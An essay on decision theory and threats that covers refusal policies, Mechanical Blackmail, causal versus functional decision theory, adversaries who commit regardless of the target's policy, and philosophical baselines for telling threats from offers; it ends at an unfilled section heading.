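# Unconditional committers and the cost of refusing threats that were never responsive

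## Threats, predictions and the case for a policy of refusal

In a conditional threat, one party declares that it will harm another unless the other does as it demands. Blackmailers, kidnappers, trade unions and nuclear powers all make such threats. Well-known advice in game theory and decision theory is for the target to adopt a refusal policy, meaning a standing disposition not to give in, fixed before any demand arrives. Adversaries mostly threaten because they expect to get something, so an adversary who can foresee a refusal has no reason to make the threat.

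That reasoning fits a responsive adversary, one that makes a demand only if it expects the target, or targets in general, to give in. Other adversaries make the demand whatever the target's policy is, perhaps because they committed themselves blindly or because they have malfunctioned. A refusal policy does not prevent threats from these unconditional committers, and a target that sticks to it suffers the threatened harm.

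### Credibility and commitment

Much of the analysis goes back to a lecture Daniel Ellsberg gave on 10 March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) reduces coercion to a small game in which the victim can comply or resist and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg meant the game to cover deterrence between states as well as blackmail, since both use threats to influence someone else's choice.

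If the victim resists, punishing them harms the threatener, for example through a prison sentence or a war, and can no longer change the victim's decision. A threatener who considers only future consequences will not punish, and a victim who sees this will resist. Threats therefore have a credibility problem. Promises have the opposite problem because, according to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, they burden their maker when they succeed, whereas threats do so when they fail.

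A threat can work even when the person making it would gain nothing by carrying it out. Tim Harford gives an example from December 1958 in a column that InvestSMART republished as *The art of blackmail* (2013). An old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter, with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it at the teller unless he filled a bag with money. He filled the bag, although if he had refused, her best course would have been to try another bank, because throwing acid would only have earned her a longer sentence. When she was arrested during a second robbery, the glass turned out to hold tap water.

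Comparing expected losses makes the teller's compliance look less foolish. A target who complies loses *c*, the value of what the threatener demands. A target who resists and expects punishment with probability *p* loses *p* × *h* on average, where *h* is the harm from the punishment. Complying therefore loses less whenever *p* is above *c*/*h*. The money belonged to the bank, so *c* was close to zero for the teller, and even a faint suspicion that the woman was mad enough to throw the stuff was reason enough to comply. Ellsberg (1960) used a similar threshold for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. His "critical risk" is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking.

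Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can make a threat plausible. He can bind himself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure what would be rational. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg believed Hitler was.

Binding oneself is the technique that matters most for what follows. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained its appeal in the essay on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threatener does not want to carry out the threat, either before the target chooses or afterwards. He still has a reason to bind himself, because doing so makes the threat more believable. If the target believes the threat, it will usually succeed, and then it never has to be carried out. Schelling illustrated this with the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about road accidents. If one driver is going too fast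 to stop and the other realises it, the other has to give way. A committed threatener likewise leaves the final choice to the target and cannot relent if the target refuses.

Targets can commit themselves too. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and trucks with signs saying the driver has no control over the alarm and locks. Obstinacy can have the same effect, and he thought real obstinacy might work better than pretended obstinacy because it is more convincing. But the threatener has to learn of it before committing himself. If he is already committed, the target's obstinacy can't deter him and both sides lose.

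Ellsberg's game leaves out the threatener's initial decision about whether to threaten and how much. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make extortion less attractive, starts with that decision. The target then gives in or holds out, and the threatener follows through or doesn't. A refusal policy fixes the target's answer in advance, and all of its benefit comes from changing the threatener's initial decision.

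### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A bank can buy a time lock, but a target with no such device can rely only on its own way of making decisions. When it faces a committed threat, there is an obvious argument for paying, and whether a rational agent should accept it depends on one's theory of rational choice.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, with the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." A causal agent treats the past as fixed and picks the act with the best consequences. This is sensible in most situations, but it causes problems when somebody has predicted what the agent will do.

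The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and she has since left. A causal agent reasons that the contents are settled, so taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000, while agents who would take only the opaque box typically get $1,000,000.

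Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the causal agent imagines the wrong alternatives. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but it would be silly to imagine one showing a different number while the other still shows 7336. Because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, an agent who imagines deciding differently should also imagine a different prediction. An agent following functional decision theory asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best result, assuming that everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions, would vary with it.

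Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai put forward in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches much the same place by another road. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure down as a formula. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and scores each one:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E)

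The sum is over the possible histories of the world. M(*f*, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements *f*, and U(E) is how good that history is. The agent chooses the mapping with the highest score. When it receives an input, it acts on the output the mapping assigns, without recalculating what would be best now. Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer a version of their theory in which the agent selects whole policies. Both kinds of agent can be called policy-choosing agents, since they pick the disposition that does best overall, counting its effect on those who predict it.

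Readers who find this metaphysically suspicious may prefer *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which describes the same behaviour as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, in which the agent keeps a commitment it would have been glad to make earlier. Many philosophers reject the theory however it is described. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even though people who do so end up poorer, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer in two related problems.

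### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to threats in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that, once running, will publish it on the internet unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. (The dollars stand for units of utility.) The blackmailer predicts the target's behavior perfectly. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the blackmail letter, which the program sends automatically.

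The program removes the credibility problem. In Ellsberg's game, the threatener still has to choose between accepting and punishing after the victim resists. Here, the program punishes resistance automatically, and nobody can prevent that by persuasion.

A causal agent that receives the letter treats the prediction and the program as fixed, because the prediction lies in the past and the program is already running. It pays, since paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. But the blackmailer went through this reasoning before she started the program, and she started it because she concluded that the agent would pay. The agent's way of making decisions therefore brought about the situation in which paying is its best option.

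A policy-choosing agent compares being disposed to pay with being disposed to refuse. If it is disposed to pay, the blackmailer foresees this, runs the program and collects $1,000. If it is disposed to refuse, she foresees this and doesn't run the program, and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses. The table shows both cases and the one the causal agent fears.

| What the target does on receiving the letter | What the blackmailer predicted | Program | Target's loss | Blackmailer's result |
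|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Payment | Runs until payment | $1,000 | Gains $1,000 |
| Would refuse, but no letter arrives | Refusal | Never runs | Nothing | No change |
| Refuses | Payment, wrongly | Runs to the end | $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000,000 |

With a perfect predictor, the last row cannot happen. That makes the instruction to refuse with the letter in hand rather odd, since an agent that follows it never holds the letter. Soares addresses this in a related case in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. A predictor has to imagine the agent reading the letter to find out what it would do. If the agent would refuse in that imagined scene, its refusal there prevents it from actually receiving the letter.

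A causal agent does not give in to all blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes another case, in which a researcher sends a stock-trading agent a message asking for $100 million. The message arrives only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Evidential decision theory, under which an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, leads the agent to pay, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. A causal agent keeps its money because paying has no effect on the scandal. It gives in to Mechanical Blackmail because paying does stop the program.

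The causal agent gives in to the blackmailer, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would have paid for the chance to bind itself to refuse, provided it could do so before she made her prediction. Both kinds of agent therefore agree in advance that a policy of refusal is valuable, but they disagree about whether to act on it once the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it would be rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had made it, even without a lock or a contract.

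Nor does the argument need a perfect predictor. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the targets who would refuse. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.0009, which is $900 on average, against a certain $1,000 for a payer. Refusal still wins, though only just. If *e* is the chance of such a mistake, a refuser loses *e* × *h* on average and a payer loses *c*, so refusing is better as long as *e* stays below *c*/*h*, here 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent should pay. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110.)

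When the harm is a thousand times the price, one mistaken threat per thousand refusers is enough to cancel the whole benefit of refusing. If the harm were only ten times the price, the blackmailer could be wrong about one refuser in ten. Prediction this rough is ordinary. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging the agent by its reputation, and a blackmailer who asks around to learn whether a target has paid before is doing something similar.

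The argument depends on the "if and only if" in the description of the case. The blackmailer looks at what the target would do and decides on that basis whether to run the program. Suppose instead that she runs it on everyone, or that a fault starts it while she is asleep. Refusing then does not prevent the letter, and a refuser who receives it loses $1,000,000, while a payer loses $1,000.

Functional decision theory already has a category for threats that do not depend on the target's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's predictor with a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion does not model anyone's decisions, so their agent treats it as fixed and smokes. A program that makes threats regardless of the target's policy resembles the lesion, and an agent certain that it faced one, with no other adversary watching, would have the same reason to pay as a causal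 decision theorist. But a letter from such a program may read exactly like one from a blackmailer who predicts the target's response, and a policy of refusal covers both. The policy must lose more than it saves once unconditional committers exceed some break-even share of adversaries. Judging whether they do requires first knowing who or what would threaten a target without caring whether it pays.

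## Adversaries that do not respond to the target's policy

An adversary decides whether to make a demand and whether to carry out the threatened harm. The first decision may depend on the answer it expects from the target, and the second on the answer it gets. An adversary could be called "unresponsive" if either decision lacks this dependence, and the two cases call for different behaviour from the target.

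### Making the demand and carrying out the harm

Both dependencies hold in Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer starts her program only if she expects payment, and the program publishes only if no payment arrives. Removing one or both dependencies gives three more cases.

| | Paying prevents the harm | Paying makes no difference to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The demand depends on the expected answer** | Mechanical Blackmail | A predictor writes to a homeowner about termites that are either there already or not |
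| **The demand comes whatever the expected answer** | A fault starts the blackmailer's program, which still stops if the target pays | A faulty program sends everyone a demand and publishes even after payment |

The termite letter comes from Yudkowsky and Soares and has the same structure as the message to the stock-trading agent. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and may write to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she will refuse.

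Suppose the chance of termites is *r*. A homeowner disposed to refuse loses *r* × $1,000,000 on average. One disposed to pay loses the same amount, because her payment does nothing about termites, and she also pays $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Refusing therefore saves (1 − *r*) × $1,000 on average, or $900 if the chance of termites is one in ten.

Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay here, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A causal agent with termites thinks she would still have received the letter and would be $1,000 poorer. A functional agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, though she would still have had termites.

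The faulty program that publishes after payment needs even less thought, since the money buys nothing and no prediction is involved. (Some malware that poses as ransomware works like this.) Whenever paying has no effect on the harm, causal and policy-choosing agents agree that the target should keep its money. (An evidential agent would still pay for the termite letter, as it would in the stock-trading case.)

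In the remaining cases, paying $1,000 would avert a loss of $1,000,000. A disposition to refuse keeps the predicting blackmailer from making the demand, but it doesn't stop a program that a fault has started. Since the two letters can look alike, the target can't simply refuse one and pay the other. Of the four cases, only the program started by a fault is hard, and it is why unconditional committers are a problem for a refusal policy.

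*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as taking an action that is hard to reverse, from conditional ones, which depend on what others do and can support precise promises or threats. By this definition, even the faulty blackmail program is a conditional commitment, because it publishes only if the target doesn't pay. Its operator is still an unconditional committer in this report's sense, because the demand goes out whatever the target's policy is. If an adversary were committed to the harm unconditionally, the target would have no reason to pay.

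### Why an adversary might not respond

**Blind commitment.** An adversary may bind itself before it learns anything about the target, sometimes because it is in a hurry. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that actors who can make incompatible commitments may fall into a "commitment race", and an actor trying to commit before a rival has little time to study the rival's policy. Refusal cannot change a commitment that is already in place. It might change the next one, if the adversary is free to choose again and remembers what it lost when the last threat failed. If the commitment also covers every future encounter, only onlookers can learn from the refusal.

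**Automation and malfunction.** During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it as an example of a credible commitment that would leave little chance to override or de-escalate once triggered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button, and various safeguards, so Perimeter was not quite the doomsday machine of *Dr. Strangelove*. The Center still thinks such a system could turn one accident into a nuclear holocaust. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) also worried that a mistake might trigger a doomsday system, and wanted the United States and Russia to take their weapons off hair-trigger alert.

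Such an accident would not be the hard case, because complying would not keep the target safe. The demand behind Perimeter is, roughly, "do not attack us", and a false alarm would launch missiles at a country that had complied. By contrast, the fault that starts the blackmail program causes it to make its demand regardless of how the target is expected to answer. A target that knows its adversary is a malfunctioning machine therefore still needs to know which part has failed before it can decide whether to comply.

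Human operators don't always stop an automated system from doing harm. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

Refusal may change what the owners of a machine like this do, even though it will never change what the machine does. They built it to influence somebody, and they still remind people that it exists. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, July 25-Aug. 1, 2025* (2025) records that the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev brought up Dead Hand in an exchange with the United States, and that President Trump said on 1 August that he had ordered nuclear submarines to move. Owners who find that a system fails to influence anyone could repair it or switch it off. They also have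 a reason not to fit it with a good override, because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene.

**Gain from the harm itself.** Some adversaries lose nothing when the target refuses. In the comments on a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one reader gives the homely example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender isn't bluffing and needs no commitment device, since repossession is simply its best option once the money stops. Refusal won't deter it now or later. (A lender who foresaw the default would not have made the loan, but then the borrower would have had no house to lose.)

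An adversary who wants the target to suffer is worse to deal with than the lender. A contract obliges the lender to leave the house alone once the owner has paid. Someone with a grudge still has it after taking the money, so he may do the harm anyway unless something else restrains him. Refusal doesn't discourage him either, because it gives him the outcome he wanted.

An adversary can care a great deal about the target's answer and still mispredict it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an extortionist that encrypts a company's data only if it predicts that the company will pay, and that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. A company with a refusal policy loses its data in that one case, which the post treats as the downside of a policy that works in all the others.

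Refusing can't undo the adversary's mistake about the target, but the adversary can learn from the refusal, which may prevent the next demand, at least if the adversary is paying attention. This adversary is disposed to respond to the target's policy, so its errors belong in the error rate *e* rather than in the share of unconditional committers. A company looking at its encrypted files can't tell which kind of adversary it faces.

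An adversary can respond to the average policy of a group without responding to any one member's. Suppose a blackmailer writes to every dentist in the country because he has found that most dentists pay. He would stop if dentists in general stopped paying, but he knows nothing about any particular dentist, so one who would refuse still gets the letter.

The philosopher Will MacAskill raises a similar case against functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. His version of Newcomb's predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Because the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's reasoning, functional decision theory treats the connection as only a statistical correlation and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. Both theories therefore advise a dentist who has received a letter, and has no other adversary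 to consider, to pay.

MacAskill thinks this exposes a defect. One could build a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, from a crude correlation to a full simulation of the agent. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse the theory's advice, which MacAskill finds implausible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the reversal and places it at the point where the agent can identify and use a connection between its decision and the prediction. An agent that finds no such connection acts as a causal agent.

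For threats, at least, the sudden change in advice seems fairly harmless. Refusing is better than paying only while *e*, the chance that a refuser gets the letter anyway, is below *c*/*h*. For the dentist, *e* is 1. If the blackmailer starts asking around about individual dentists, *e* falls gradually, and the advice changes when *e* falls below *c*/*h*. It is not unusual for a gradual change in the facts to change the best option suddenly. However, it is still unclear which correlations should count as the dentist's own influence on *e*, and that part of MacAskill's objection remains unanswered.

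One dentist's refusal has no effect on the letter she has already received and very little on later ones, because among 10,000 dentists it lowers the payment rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. If all the dentists refused, the letters would stop.

### A stone with "Threat" written on it

Samin's post also describes the limiting case, in which the other player is a stone with the word "Threat" written on it. The stone stands for a player whose behaviour is completely fixed, in a game with known payoffs. A literal stone has no model of the target and no memory of earlier refusals, so nothing the target does can change its behaviour.

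Samin's advice is nevertheless to treat the stone like any other threatener. The target should respond to what the other player does and ignore what goes on inside it, because then people will throw fewer stones. (For Samin this means giving in some of the time, at a rate low enough that threatening doesn't pay.)

A commenter objected that a driver will swerve for a boulder rolling towards the car, and for a charging animal too stupid to model anyone's thoughts. But if targets make exceptions for boulders and animals, adversaries gain by resembling them. Samin replied that the agents described in the post do swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody created to influence them.

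This reply makes the stone's history decisive. A boulder that fell and a boulder that somebody pushed may be identical inside and roll in the same way, so looking only at the other player's behaviour won't separate them. The target needs to know whether anyone is uphill. Another commenter made a related point: someone who turns into a rock for one interaction and collects the benefit afterwards is still an agent, and so is someone who sends a minion. Refusal can't change the rock, but it might change whoever sends the next one. (If nobody sent it, one may doubt that it is making a threat at all.)

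### When poor prediction is an advantage

A rock can do well against an opponent that reasons. The same comment thread includes a game in which two players divide $10 and one of them is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The other player knows exactly what the rock will do. If that player responds optimally, it accepts $1, and the rock gets $9 without predicting anything.

Steven Brams analysed this effect in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver can perfectly predict what the other will do, and the other knows this, the other drives straight on. The predictor foresees this and has to swerve. Brams considered the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken,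 when one player is known to be omniscient, the opponent gets his best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one.

Brams thought the players could escape the paradox if they kept moving after their initial choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that they cannot escape it in normal games, where each player chooses only once. Committed threats look more like Jordan's games, since an adversary who has irrevocably committed himself has given up his later moves.

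The same thing can happen with extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when one side predicts better than the other, the worse predictor benefits. It can commit itself knowing that the better predictor will notice, which is much like moving first.

The better predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study games in which one player predicts the other's choice with a known accuracy above one half, and a simple threat can take that form. Suppose the adversary cannot predict the target at all. The target recognises a real commitment with probability *a*, pays if it does, and refuses if it doesn't. If carrying out the threat costs the adversary *k*, committing gains it *c* with probability *a* and loses it *k* with probability 1 − *a*. Committing is therefore worthwhile when

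*a* > *k* / (*c* + *k*).

If carrying out the threat costs the adversary as much as the demand is worth, the target only has to read the adversary correctly more than half the time for the threat to be profitable on average. In Mechanical Blackmail, where publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 and she would gain only $1,000 from payment, the target would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases, threatening becomes more attractive as the target gets better at reading the adversary.

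This assumes that the target chooses its best response to whatever it foresees. If it refuses regardless, the blind adversary loses *k* every time it commits. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions this possibility as a "dumb" strategy of committing never to give in. A commenter on Samin's post points out that a target's reason for adopting a strategy that ignores the threatener is also a threatener's reason for adopting one that ignores the target. The commenter allows that something, such as cooperation among targets, might favour the targets, but sees possible advantages for threateners as well. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents who can read each other's source code. If neither side adjusts to the other, the adversary threatens, the target refuses and the harm follows, whether the adversary was unable to predict the target or chose not to.

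## What counts as a threat, and whether an unconditional committer makes one

A target that refused every conditional demand would deter responsive adversaries, but it could not buy bread, because a shopkeeper who keeps the bread unless the customer pays is also making a conditional demand. Advocates of refusal therefore recommend refusing only threats and accepting trades. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's version of the rule, which is that an agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers but not to threats.

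To follow this rule, a target has to tell threats from trades. The wording of a demand doesn't help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both have the form "I will do C if and only if you do A". A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug. Listing everyone's payoffs isn't enough either. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), Vladimir Nesov observes that without some further standard, a person who refrains from blowing up your car would count as having given you a charitable gift.

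Most philosophers distinguish threats from offers by comparing whichever outcome of a proposal the target likes less with a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise be in. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline. A robber who will hurt a passerby unless she hands over her valuables is making a threat, because people can normally keep their valuables without being hurt. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if the customer pays is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays, so a customer who refuses is no worse off.

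Stuart Armstrong's post *Extortion and trade negotiations* builds a baseline, which he calls the default, into a small game. The adversary can leave the default alone or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and an adversary who meets resistance can carry out the threat or drop it. Armstrong counts this as extortion if four conditions hold:

- Surrender is the adversary's best outcome.
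- The target prefers the default to surrendering.
- The adversary would rather keep the default, or drop the threat, than carry it out.
- The target prefers the default to suffering the threatened harm.

The last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining. Traders often threaten to walk away, but walking away only returns the other side to the default.

Every condition except the first mentions the default, so people who disagree about the default will disagree about who is extorting whom. Armstrong writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

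### Expected behaviour and required behaviour

The modern philosophical debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" here can mean either what is predicted to happen or what people morally ought to do.

Nozick saw that the same proposal can be an offer by one baseline and a threat by another. In his example, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The slave expected a beating anyway, so the proposal is an offer by the predictive baseline. It is a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

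Michael Gorr replied that if preferences determine which baseline to use when the baselines differ, it is unclear why they shouldn't always determine the baseline. But if they always did, a power company would be coercing everyone whose supply it cuts off for not paying, because customers would prefer free electricity.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work, uses a moral test for threats. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017) gives an example that shows the appeal of this test. Someone says he won't investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000. This is acceptable if he is a private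 investigator but wrong if he is a police detective, because a detective has a duty to investigate.

Other replies tried to remove the proposer's influence from the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected to be, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" rather than one based on expectations. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a pittance for work. If the employer has also been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the offer with what the worker could have got without that interference, and calls the offer coercive.

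### What the adversary would otherwise have done

A simple way to remove the adversary's influence is to suppose that it does nothing. Nesov starts from this baseline because people ordinarily think of harm as worse than inaction and help as better. It works for car bombs and groceries, but less well for a bystander who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, an example from the comments on his post. If the bystander did nothing, the child would drown, so by this baseline the bystander is offering a service, but most people would call the demand extortion.

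Another commenter suggested asking what the other player would do if he did not think the target responded to incentives. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested nearly the same test, asking what the adversary would do if it thought extortion was impossible. A bystander who demands payment to save the child is then an extortionist if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, but is selling a rescue if he would have walked on.

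In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge develops a detailed test of this kind to try to explain why courts sometimes cancel and sometimes enforce agreements that one party obtained by threatening to do something lawful. He calls a threat "contrived" if the adversary would not have taken the threatened action had no threat been possible. If the adversary would have taken it anyway, he calls the statement an "uncontrived warning".

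His proof compares three outcomes of a dispute over an existing contract. The parties can keep the original contract (C) or agree to a modified one (M), or the adversary can carry out the threatened action (T). A target who gives in to a real threat must rank these C > M > T, and the adversary must like M best. The result then depends on how the adversary ranks C and T.

| Adversary's ranking | Type | If no threat were possible | Effect on the target |
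|---|---|---|---|
| M > T > C | Uncontrived warning | T happens | Worse off, because it loses the chance to agree to M |
| M > C > T | Contrived threat | C continues | Better off, because it keeps the terms it preferred |

A 2012 Supreme Court case involved both a contrived threat and an uncontrived warning. Congress wanted the states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and threatened to withdraw their existing funding if they refused. According to Elhauge, this threat was contrived because Congress preferred the existing programme to no programme. The Court struck it down. Congress could also withhold the new money from states that didn't expand Medicaid. This was an uncontrived warning because Congress didn't want to provide that money without the expansion, and the Court allowed it.

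Elhauge wants courts to refuse to enforce any modification that a contrived threat produced. Adversaries would then gain nothing from such threats and would stop making them. In effect, the court adopts a refusal policy on behalf of every target. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar propose instead that courts enforce the new terms whenever the threat was credible, because the target was better off agreeing. A causal agent reasons the same way once it has received the threat. Elhauge objects that this reasoning takes the threat as given, when the rule is meant to prevent it.

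A contrived threat can be credible. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program will certainly publish, but the blackmailer would never have written it if she couldn't threaten anyone with it. Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings is less strict, because he considers what the adversary would have wanted to do immediately before speaking. By that standard, an adversary that had already committed itself to acting would only be giving a warning. Elhauge considers earlier choices too, and counts any commitment made for the sake of the threat as part of the contrivance.

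### The baselines applied to the same cases

Suppose a neighbour plays loud music because he enjoys it, and offers to turn it down for $10. A second neighbour plays the same music at the same volume, but does so to get people to pay him $10 to stop. A photographer offers to sell an adulterous couple the pictures of their affair. A tax authority demands money and fines or jails people who don't pay. The tax authority is an unconditional committer, because its policy of punishing non-payers doesn't depend on whether people would give in to it.

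| Case | Expected course of events | What the adversary ought to do | Adversary does nothing | No threat possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who enjoys the music | Not a threat | Threat only if the noise violates a right | Threat | Not a threat |
| Neighbour who plays it to be paid | Not a threat once the noise is routine | Threat only if the noise violates a right | Threat | Threat |
| Photographer with no other use for the pictures | Threat | Depends on whether publishing is wrong | Threat | Threat |
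| Photographer who would otherwise publish | Not a threat if such pictures normally appear | Depends on whether publishing is wrong | Threat | Not a threat |
| Tax authority | Not a threat, since penalties are routine | Not a threat if the tax is just | Threat | Threat, as regards the penalty |
| Stone | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

Only the last column reliably separates the two neighbours, and it also predicts what refusing will achieve. If everybody knew that the person next door never paid, the second neighbour would turn his music off and the first would keep playing. Gorr would put both neighbours in the same category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

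The price is a problem even with the first neighbour. Suppose loud music is worth $4 to him and quiet is worth $30 to the person next door. Any price in between benefits both. But he would have settled for a little over $4 if he couldn't hold out for more, so in a sense he contrived the rest of the $10. Equally, she would have paid nearly $30 if she couldn't hold out for less. Elhauge concedes that his test doesn't help in negotiations like this, where there is no market price to use as a baseline. A target who took the test literally would refuse to pay $10 and lose a deal that would have left her $20 better off.

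He can say more when there is a market price. In one of his examples, a supplier has promised metal castings at 50 cents each but demands 75 cents after metal prices rise. Rivals are selling the same castings for 55 cents. The supplier may be unable to go on at 50 cents, so a threat to stop delivering unless the price rose to 55 cents could be an uncontrived warning. The demand for 75 cents is a contrived threat. A single demand can therefore be partly a warning and partly a threat.

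It is hard to decide how much of the photographer's history to examine. Armstrong begins with a photographer who took pictures of a couple in order to sell them the pictures, then varies the story. In one version, the couple just happened to be in the background. In another, the photographer hangs around places where lovers meet, hoping for extra income. In a third, no photographer chooses those places deliberately, but those who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only the ones near the lovers remain. None of them planned this, but most would also have changed jobs if couples couldn't be induced to buy.

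Elhauge would ask what the photographer would do with the pictures if he couldn't sell them to the couple. An investigative reporter would publish them, so a reporter's proposal is uncontrived. Someone with no use for the pictures probably wouldn't bother to publish, since it takes effort to document a story well enough to survive a libel suit. (Elhauge thinks the law may still void the reporter's bargain if the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because it concerns a crime.)

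Moral baselines have a different problem with blackmail, because publishing is often permissible. White uses this as evidence against the view that a threat is wrong only when carrying it out would be wrong. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) argues that the proposal is coercive and the agreement is fraudulent. Such an account may explain why blackmail is wrong, but the couple can't use it to predict whether the pictures will appear if they refuse.

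The tax authority is the most awkward case for anyone who wants to refuse everything in the last column. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that blurs into extortion. If penalties never got anyone to pay, a government would have little reason to spend money jailing people who didn't. The penalty is therefore contrived, and a target that refused all contrived threats would refuse to pay taxes.

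Elhauge leaves such cases out because a government that may compel people doesn't need their agreement. The power to compel also matters to a target that cares only about consequences, since an authority that can take the money from wages or a bank account will collect the tax anyway, and refusing only adds the penalty. But a state too weak to seize anything would depend on the threat alone, and then the no-threat baseline does put it in the same category as the neighbour who plays music for money. Anyone who thinks people should pay that state has to give a moral reason.

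Armstrong accepts results like these. His definition of extortion has nothing to do with fairness, and he thinks many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion, depending on the default.

### The argument that a committer makes no threat

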